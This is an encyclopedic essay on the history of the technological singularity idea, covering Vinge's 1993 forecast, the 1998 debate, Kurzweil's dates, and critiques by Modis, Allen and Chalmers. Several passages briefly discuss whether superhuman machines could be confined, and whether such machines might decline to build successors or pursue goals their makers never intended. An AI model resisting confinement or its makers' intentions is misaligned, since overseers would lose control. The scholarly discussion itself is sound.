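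People seem to have read the paper despite the AI winter. NASA put it on its technical reports server, and Vinge let anyone copy, translate or distribute the whole text. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue, and Moravec's website carried a copy titled *Technological Singularity* (1993). The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that the idea had been the topic of thousands of conversations.

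### The argument in steps

1. There are four routes to intelligence greater than human: computers that are "awake", networks together with their users, people closely linked to their machines, and biologically improved people.
2. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which has improved at a steady rate for decades.
3. If that continues, somebody will create greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years.
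4. Once such intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time.
5. Every advance in automation gives its owners such an advantage, whether economic, military or artistic, that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first.
6. So if the singularity can happen, it will, and people can influence only the conditions in which it starts.

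Vinge took the existence of four possible routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. This adds less support than it seems to, because three of the four would stall together if hardware stopped improving. Most of the case for his date therefore depends on the trend in computer hardware, for which he cites Moravec's *Mind Children*.

He supports step 4 with an analogy. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because they can test a new solution only by trying it in the world. People can run through "what if?" questions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to surpass us in the same way, by running such simulations faster still. But a simulation gives this advantage only where it is good enough to replace the trial. Engineers can simulate a bridge reliably, but our knowledge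 of the body limits how well we can simulate a drug's effects.

The argument from competition explains why a country acting alone would hesitate to stop. It doesn't rule out an agreement between rivals who could check on each other, and Vinge simply asserted that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result. Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines and use them safely, but Vinge thought confinement was impractical.

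### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a stricter test than human-level AI. He named specific years because the science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. A forecaster who always says "within thirty years" never has to admit a mistake, and Vinge wanted to avoid that ambiguity.

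Other remarks in the paper are less precise about timing. "Within thirty years" means by 2023, seven years before the end of the window. Vinge also writes that he would be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, which suggests about 2013, though twenty may just be a round number.

Vinge gave no probability, and people use "surprised" for anything from a one-in-five chance to one in a hundred. He also discussed separately whether the singularity might never happen, a case that "after 2030" doesn't cover. The window could therefore be read as a conditional forecast that the singularity, if it comes, will probably come in those years. But in the sentence just before it, Vinge wrote without any condition that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within the next thirty years. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, that would count against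 him on either reading, though less heavily on the conditional one.

Vinge soon went back to relative dates. In a 1996 essay for a British science-fiction convention, which he attached to his replies to critics two years later, he wrote that computers would probably reach superhuman power "within the next thirty years". That means by 2026, which is still inside the window, but the thirty-year date had moved three years later in the three years since the 1993 paper, which is the pattern Platt had mocked.

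### How far the hardware had to go

In August 1992 Thinking Machines, the company where Waltz worked, held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". According to Vinge, the participants generally agreed that a mind could exist without a biological brain, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers were at most a thousand times slower than a brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers might be ten billion times too slow.

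Converting these gaps into dates requires a doubling time, which the paper does not give. If computers double in power every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or five years. A gap of three orders of magnitude would then close in 15 years, in 2007, and a gap of ten orders in 50 years, in 2042. The table adds the rates that Waltz and Moravec had used.

| How far the best machine of 1992 falls short | Doubling every 12 months (Waltz) | Every 18 months | Every 24 months (Moravec) |
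|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| A million times | 2012 | 2022 | 2032 |
| Ten billion times | 2025 | 2042 | 2058 |

As with Moravec's figures, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only a few years. But the estimates of the two minorities at the workshop differed by a factor of ten million, which moves the date by 35 years in the middle column. A steady curve can't settle that dispute, because it gives no information about the brain.

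Vinge thought that with the larger gap the singularity might never come, rather than come around 2042, because hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s. Chips get harder to design as they get more complex, so hardware keeps improving steadily only if engineers can increasingly automate the design. He doesn't spell out the connection, but presumably machines ten billion times weaker than a brain would not be intelligent enough to take over that work. Step 2 of the argument is therefore less independent than it looks, since Vinge expected hardware to keep improving partly because he expected machines to become intelligent enough to help.

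Vinge thought the software would come later than the hardware. A computer weaker than a brain could in principle run a human-level mind very slowly, but he considered this far-fetched. Writing the software would probably involve many false starts and experiments, so he expected self-aware machines only after the hardware had become "substantially more powerful" than a brain. If "substantially" means a hundred times, this adds ten years at the 18-month doubling rate, and the most optimistic date in the middle column becomes 2017.

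Most of the workshop put hardware parity between 2002 and 2032, almost the same years in which Vinge expected superhuman intelligence. His forecast ended in 2030, so late parity would leave little time to develop the software. If parity came after 2030, the forecast would fail even if the software took no time.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind equivalent to a human's that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind that is better in some way that extra speed can't provide. To explain the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

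Vinge couldn't say exactly what strong superhumanity would be like, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought ideas of good and evil wouldn't fit this world, even if its makers had planned it kindly, because those ideas assume separate individuals who stay the same.

This distinction weakens the argument from hardware. Faster computers can turn a human-level mind into a weakly superhuman one, but according to the dog example, they can't make it strongly superhuman. That would take a better design, and there is no trend from which to predict when somebody will find one. Yet Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity, and most of his reasons for calling that world strange depend on it.

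Vinge also discussed dangers that he thought Good had neglected. The human race might become extinct, but he thought there could be worse outcomes. Larger minds might use human-level minds as components, and some of these components might be very like people but with a single-minded dedication that we would treat as a mental illness. Vinge recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He thought it was a wonderful idea, but he couldn't find where Good had published it, and he admitted that the benefit of following it was hard to express in terms of game theory.

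### Intelligence amplification

Vinge used the term *intelligence amplification*, or IA, for reaching superhuman intelligence by improving people, their tools and their networks. IA resembles the partnership between people and computers that Licklider hoped for in 1960, but Licklider expected that partnership to be an interim stage, while Vinge thought IA could lead to the singularity.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) would probably be much easier than building a separate AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. It was also happening without anyone planning it. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. But if people with computers could already get superhuman scores in 1993 and no runaway growth in intelligence followed, then a superhuman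 score isn't enough for a singularity, and it isn't clear what further improvement would be needed.

Vinge suggested projects in intelligence amplification (IA) that researchers could begin at once. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers, which might do as much for IA as admitting computers had done for AI. Programs that advised managers could take guidance from them as well as give it. He also wanted interfaces that worked away from a desk, and software that made a group more effective than its members. A link that carried even 100 bits a second out of the brain would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous number of electrodes in exactly the right places. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before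 anything else did.

Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was safer than AI, but he reported that he hadn't. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one, because millions of years of evolution have made people see competition as deadly.

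### Signs that it was coming, or wasn't

Vinge described the signs he expected as the singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Other creative people would run into the same difficulty as science-fiction writers. Comic-book writers had already told him they worried about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The final step might surprise even the researchers who took it. He imagined one of them protesting that all their previous models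 had been "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters.

Vinge wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, the main sign would be that hardware performance levelled off. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". They would probably call it a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

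Unemployment and hardware progress are the most useful of these signs because people measure both, but neither is decisive. Computers that improved for decades and then stopped would still automate many jobs along the way, and chips might stop improving for physical reasons unrelated to whether machines can think.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge added another reason why the singularity might not happen. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the rule of thumb that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Under the Counterpoint, the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of the hardware then adds the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware brings only linear improvement in software. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, and he called his own wording "a bungle" because he had no way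 to measure what software achieves. He would bet on the Counterpoint if the largest systems kept failing and their builders kept treating them as ordinary engineering. If builders turned instead to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described by comparing them to animals.

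### The discussion of 1998

Those replies were part of a debate that Hanson organised because he thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. An open discussion followed for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, whose members were mostly enthusiasts for radical technology. Hanson had also invited Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and Stent, whose work Vinge had built on, but none of them was among the thirteen. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

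Most of Vinge's critics accepted that machines would one day surpass people. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that human-level machines were possible at all, and he noticed that these critics mainly doubted that the world would be unknowable afterwards.

#### Whether anyone can see past it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom split Vinge's idea into three claims: superintelligence, very rapid progress, and unpredictability. He accepted that the first two might be true without the third. He also pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring it about in a good way, since they couldn't tell which actions would help. Vinge's 1993 paper is open to this objection because he urges people to use their freedom to set the initial conditions, although he admits that the right nudge may not be clear.

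Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. So to predict the future in outline, one should ask who was likely to build it and what they wanted. This answers the argument that people couldn't know what greater minds would want, but only if serious mistakes are unlikely. Bostrom's example was a machine whose goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought the only implausible thing about such a machine was that somebody would choose to build it, but somebody could also build it by accident.

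The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a useful prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. Physics also rules some things out for any mind, however intelligent. In 1982, using only facts known since the 1920s, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So we may be able to work out further limits on superhuman machines now.

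Hanson attacked the comparison with goldfish, arguing that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already know a good deal about minds in general. In a post collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney added that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly doesn't understand butterfly collecting, but it avoids collectors by keeping away from large animals.

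Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he now defended a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He sketched a superhuman mind that people could partly imagine. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but an enormous number of unconscious processes would give it extraordinarily good intuition. He also repeated that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

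Hanson found it hard to object to the milder claim that the future is only harder to understand. That claim is much weaker than Vinge's earlier descriptions. In 1983 he had called the change "impenetrable", and in 1993 he had described an opaque wall across the future. Under the milder claim, novelists and planners could still do their work, though it would be more difficult.

#### Whether the gains would run out

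Hanson's main objection was to the runaway. He described a common picture in which an engineer works on making itself 1% more intelligent, and each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose that the first improvement takes a month. The result depends on whether the task gets harder:

| How much more work each improvement takes than the last | Time per improvement | What happens to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
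| The same amount | Falls by about 1% each time | Becomes infinite after 101 months |
| 1% more | Stays at a month | Doubles every 70 months |
| 2% more | Rises by about 1% each time | First doubling takes about 100 months, the next about 200 |

In all three cases the engineer keeps improving itself, and being more intelligent always helps. An explosion occurs only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the task.

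Hanson thought that improvements usually get harder as people get better at making them, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for a century without accelerating. Better computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips were still improving at the same rate. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar point in the discussion that Finney and colleagues published. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and this feedback loop had so far produced exponential growth. He saw no reason why the next stage should be explosive.

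The record of chips fits the middle row of the table best, but this is weaker evidence against a runaway than it seems, because people still did the creative part of the work and their brains were not getting any faster. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, since computers still supplied only a tiny share of the world's thinking, and that they could supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then growth might settle at one doubling every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for what Vinge described.

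Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything more intelligent. He pointed out that billions of human-level intelligences already existed, and that the cognitive scientists among them had not yet made anybody more intelligent. He argued that even very fast minds would have to wait for experiments and for slower people and companies to cooperate. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

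Vinge answered by repeating the comparison with natural selection. Hanson recognised this as a restatement of a paragraph from the 1993 paper, and took it to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over most of the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Vinge's analogy shows that a new way of solving problems can be much faster than an old one, but not how much faster the next one would be, and his forecast of a transition lasting perhaps "a month or two" depended on that figure.

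Hanson thought a dramatic change was possible. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June, he had concluded from historical trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about 150 years.

#### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The goldfish comparison also assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each one unable to understand those far above it. Hanson thought this ignored what the sciences of mind had learned. Animals have impressive specialized skills but little ability to abstract, while computers could do general calculation but had few useful skills. He thought people succeeded because they had both specialized skills and general abilities, so a mind could be far ahead of us in some ways and we could still understand it.

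Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, made a similar argument about hardware. He argued that if a computer could match a small insect in 1998, forty years of faster chips would only produce "a lot of very fast insects". Nielsen doubted that intelligence leads to power. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and argued that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly want different things.

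Vinge agreed that people and superhuman minds might coexist, and that people might not even recognise such a mind as intelligent. He could not easily claim that intelligence lies on a single scale, since he had used the example of a fast dog to distinguish speed of thought from quality. But the objection weakens the case for runaway improvement less than it weakens the claim that the outcome is unpredictable, because Good's argument requires only machines that excel at designing machines.

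#### Vinge's odds

By mid-September Vinge had reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress it made would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson's exasperated reply, included in Finney and colleagues, begins "O.K. Uncle." Hanson had expected a specific theory. He now thought Vinge meant only that big changes would follow superhuman minds, and that Vinge considered his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast separate from the concept and wouldn't defend them. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had given reasons for both opinions in 1993, though he added little to them in 1998.

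In the same message Vinge called it "really foolish" to bet, then ranked the possibilities. He thought the most likely was a very sudden transition that started in a network of many small processors. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their own systems. Third was a gentle transition in which people and machines gradually formed one global organism. He recalled that when this version came up at an AI conference in 1982, somebody in the audience said it had happened centuries ago. Intelligence amplification tied with it for third place.

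## The idea becomes a movement, 1990 to 2011

The Extropians list, where people argued over Vinge's idea in 1998, began in the early 1990s. Its members discussed life extension, nanotechnology and thinking machines, and because they didn't need research grants, the AI winter didn't stop them. In 1991 one member, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word *Singularitarian* for a person who believed in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring one about. By 2009 such people had an institute, a yearly conference and something like a university.

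### The Singularity Institute and its backers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American, was 17 when he published a web essay on the singularity in 1996. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes from it in *The Singularity* (2010). Like Solomonoff, Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling of computing speed would take half as long as the last, but his first doubling took two years instead of four. On that assumption, speed would grow without limit within four years of the first human-level machines. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the date and the argument from hardware trends.

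In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. He originally wanted to speed up the development of superhuman AI. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he started working on how to make one friendly. He also ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the highest level on his scale of how strange a future a person could discuss calmly.

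Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, became one of the institute's main backers and helped start the Singularity Summit, which the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. The first summit was at Stanford, and its speakers included doubters such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Chalmers spoke at the 2009 summit in New York. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* describes hundreds of "singularitarians" gathering in New York again in October 2011.

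Singularity University opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley, with support from Google. Its founders were the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran prize competitions for spaceflight. It gave entrepreneurs and executives short courses on fast-changing technologies but did not grant degrees.

Much of the movement's money thus came from the software and internet business, which was growing while AI was out of favour. Chalmers found that most academics had ignored the singularity, perhaps because it was so speculative, though Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000, and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford later held others.

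### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Most people who heard of the singularity in these years heard Kurzweil's version of it. In The Technium, an online book, Kevin Kelly wrote that Kurzweil had "seized on this metaphor" of Vinge's. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the theory, and his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added the dates. The theory has three parts:

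1. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the rate of growth itself grows.
3. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, and then another replaces it and the growth continues.

Kurzweil thought the same law applied to biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear and develop, while our species took only hundreds of thousands.

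His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upward instead. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected a sixth to take over when chips reached their limits, no later than 2019.

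The chart is good evidence about computing. Kurzweil extended the law to progress in general, where there is much less to measure. He claimed that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, because the rate was doubling every decade. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives about that number. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. A rate that rises smoothly gives about 15,000. But Kurzweil has no unit of progress comparable to instructions per second, so if a historian thought the rate doubled every thirty years, their disagreement would be hard to settle.

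### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil's 2005 book gives a sequence of dates:

| When | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| By 2010 | A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power |
| Around 2020 | A $1,000 computer does |
| Mid-2020s | Brain scans have led to an effective model of human intelligence |
| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test by conversing like a person |
| Early 2030s | Computers have more total capacity than all living human brains |
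| 2045 | The singularity |

He put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. Yet he expected a $1,000 computer to match it ten years earlier than Moravec had, because he thought computing was improving much faster. He and Moravec, like Moravec and Waltz, disagreed more about the brain's computing power and the pace of improvement in computers than their dates suggest.

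Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil gave a specific source for the software. He expected scanners to improve exponentially until researchers could record the brain in detail and copy its methods. His 2029 date therefore depends on progress in neuroscience as well as computing. Mitch Kapor, who had made his name in personal-computer software, bet him $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Kurzweil's admirers pointed to his earlier successes, though IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found his predictions difficult to score.

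The date of 2045 is a different kind of forecast, because an exponential curve has no special point that would mark the year. Kurzweil called the singularity the "nearly vertical phase" of growth, but how steep the curve looks depends on the scale of the graph. He chose 2045 because he expected machines by then to have about a billion times the power of all today's human brains, which he judged enough to transform human life. At one doubling a year, a threshold of a million times would have given a date about ten years earlier.

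Life after the singularity is also easier to foresee in Kurzweil's account than in Vinge's. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and become far more intelligent themselves, so that civilisation would remain human. He thought we could already say meaningful things about that future.

### Modis and the S-curve

In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, called Kurzweil's book one of the most serious on the subject. But he complained that Kurzweil hadn't defined his terms precisely, checked his data carefully or estimated his uncertainties.

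Kurzweil charted milestones in the history of life and technology, combining fifteen lists by other people to avoid choosing the events himself. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which he took as evidence of acceleration.

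But people tend to list recent events in more detail. Suppose somebody in 1900 picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on this chart, and the acceleration seems to reach its climax around 1900. Somebody who does the same in 2000 gets the same line, with the climax around 2000. Using fifteen lists doesn't remove this bias if everyone who wrote them shares it. Kelly made this complaint in the title of an essay, "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, defended the chart and explained that he meant a horizon that is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity.

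Modis had made his own list of milestones from thirteen sources, including himself. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he fitted an S-curve to the milestones and concluded that the pace of change had peaked around 1990. Modis therefore expected a slowdown, whereas Kurzweil saw runaway growth in the same kind of data.

Modis's more basic objection concerns all exponential growth. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every real growth process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, the shortfall below the matching exponential is always the same percentage as the share of the ceiling already reached:

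| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 times |
| 13% | 13% | About 8 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |

Modis calculated that the "knee", where growth starts to look explosive, comes at the latest when the growing quantity reaches about 13% of its ceiling. From that level it can double only about three more times, but Kurzweil's forecast required 25 doublings between 2020 and 2045, at one a year.

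Kurzweil had answered this in 2001 with the third part of his law. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, but the next one starts before the last has flattened, so together they keep rising. Modis later replied that the combined curve must flatten too. Kurzweil agreed that there was a final limit but calculated that physics would allow computing trillions of times more powerful than the singularity required.

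The dispute is therefore about the height of the ceiling, which can't be inferred from the shape of the curve. At 1% of the ceiling, an S-curve is only 1% below an exponential, a gap far too small to detect in a chart of old computers. Modis is right that the growth has to end, but that doesn't show it will end before 2045. Kurzweil's physical limit doesn't show that growth will last until then, since a technology can become too expensive to improve long before it reaches that limit.

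Modis also offered a more direct test in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He pointed out that American GDP was no longer growing exponentially. He calculated that, if milestones followed the exponential pattern, 2025 alone should have more of them than the whole twentieth century, and he thought such events were already overdue. This counts against Kurzweil's law of general progress, if people can agree on what a milestone is, but not against his chart of computers.

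### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who also paid for a large brain-research institute, attacked the software half of the forecast. In October 2011, around the time of that year's Summit, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in Technology Review. They allowed that a singularity might one day occur, but thought it would be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks down their case:

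1. Human-level AI requires software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, and none of the other routes is likely to work by then either.

Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". The more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. Exponentially better tools may therefore produce only steady progress. This resembles Hanson's 1998 objection, applied to neuroscience.

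Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had written specifically to answer such criticisms. One of his standing answers, reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, is that the design of the brain can't be more complicated than the genome, which contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information without its repetitions. He added that researchers already had working models of several dozen brain regions.

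The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's initial design has to be, but not how hard that description is to find or understand. A genome works only inside a cell, and a short set of instructions can produce a result that nobody could predict by reading them. Kurzweil's figure is therefore a better reply to the claim that the brain is too large to copy than to the complexity brake.

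Step 2 is the weaker part of Allen's case. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, he and Greaves compared the brain to a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because we also need to know how the parts work together. That is true, but engineers built aircraft that fly faster than any bird without simulating one. If people can build intelligence without first understanding the brain, the complexity brake slows neuroscience without necessarily slowing AI. Allen's argument is most damaging to Kurzweil because Kurzweil himself had chosen to pursue AI by understanding the brain.

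### Three schools under one name

By 2007 *singularity* had so many meanings that Yudkowsky tried to sort them out. On his institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, gave each school a moderate claim and a strong one:

| School | Moderate claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
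| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything after they arrive | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, until physical limits intervene | Good, Yudkowsky |

The moderate claims support each other, but the strong ones conflict. Kurzweil expected human-level machines in 2029 and then extended the same smooth curve for another sixteen years. On the strong event-horizon view, nobody can predict what happens in those years. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, the curve should be much steeper after 2029, because faster and better minds would be doing the research. If machines began to design computers in 2029 and progress sped up as Yudkowsky's 1996 essay describes, computing speed would grow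 without limit by 2033, and the last twelve years of Kurzweil's curve would never happen.

Kurzweil might answer that his law already includes such feedback, since the rate of growth grows too. But he measured that growth while people were doing the research, so we can't infer from it how much the rate would change once machines did the research.

Yudkowsky rejected a definition from an old Extropian FAQ, in which the singularity was the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He said it was only a definition and came with no argument. That time is the middle of an S-curve, so anyone who used the definition could have accepted Modis's date of about 1990 for the singularity.

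### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers took *singularity* in the third sense and tried to state Good's argument precisely enough for opponents to say where it fails. He calls a machine at least as intelligent as an average human *AI*. *AI+* is more intelligent than any human, and *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
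2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step holds only if no "defeater", such as a disaster or a ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused, in a talk, to define his terms, but the published paper defines them.

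Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do so faster. Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method, but improving a brain simulation only makes it a closer copy of a human brain. Chalmers therefore thinks simulation would have to be combined with another method to exceed the human level.

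Premise 3 relies on an assumption that Good left unstated, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, the total increase is only about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, though he thinks the thesis is plausible. He points out that Turing designed a computer even though the difference in intelligence between him and an average person is fairly small. But Turing had colleagues and a century of mathematics to build on, so the example doesn't isolate what his intelligence contributed. Thorstad (2022) later argued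 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's defence relied on implausible assumptions about growth.

Chalmers also shows that the argument works without a single scale of intelligence, as long as one ability, such as programming, improves itself and other abilities improve along with it. Programming ability might explode without bringing much wisdom or happiness, and the explosion would then matter less than people expected.

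He thinks the likeliest obstacle is motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decline to build their successors. He asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government would prevent the research. Most thought it would not, because a foreign power would then build the machines first. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993.

Chalmers was much more cautious about dates than Kurzweil. He thought the biggest bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He defined "before long" as within centuries so that his argument would not depend on such guesses.

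Academic philosophers did respond. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers 26 contributions to a symposium on the paper.

### Vinge considers failure

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome if civilisation avoided catastrophe. As in 1998, he thought software was the most likely reason one might not happen. Allen made a similar case in 2011.

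In his talk, Vinge described three futures without a singularity. In the first, the nuclear powers return to confrontation and eventually fight. In the second, progress slows and people use what they have to build a long and prosperous golden age. In the third, civilisation collapses and recovers repeatedly. Vinge considered nuclear war the greatest danger and thought self-sufficient settlements in space were worth building as insurance, whether or not superhuman machines ever arrived.

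### A religious hope in secular form

Other critics thought the movement's appeal was religious. The writer Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" became a common joke about it. *The notion of singularity ... is a religion* (2019) quotes an essay in which Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, objected to the idea of the singularity as "some sort of saviour or judgment day".

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a fuller case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the present world is deeply unsatisfactory, a complete transformation is certain and near, and people will live on in a perfected world with new bodies. In the modern version, computers provide the new world and copied minds replace the resurrected dead.

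The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil well. He wrote that evolution moves towards the qualities people attribute to God, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has said he hopes to recreate his dead father. The comparison fits Vinge poorly, because he did not promise salvation and thought humanity might become extinct. In *On Not Dying* (2020), the anthropologist Abou Farman looked for the origins of technological immortality in secular thought, which offers no afterlife but places great value on extending life.

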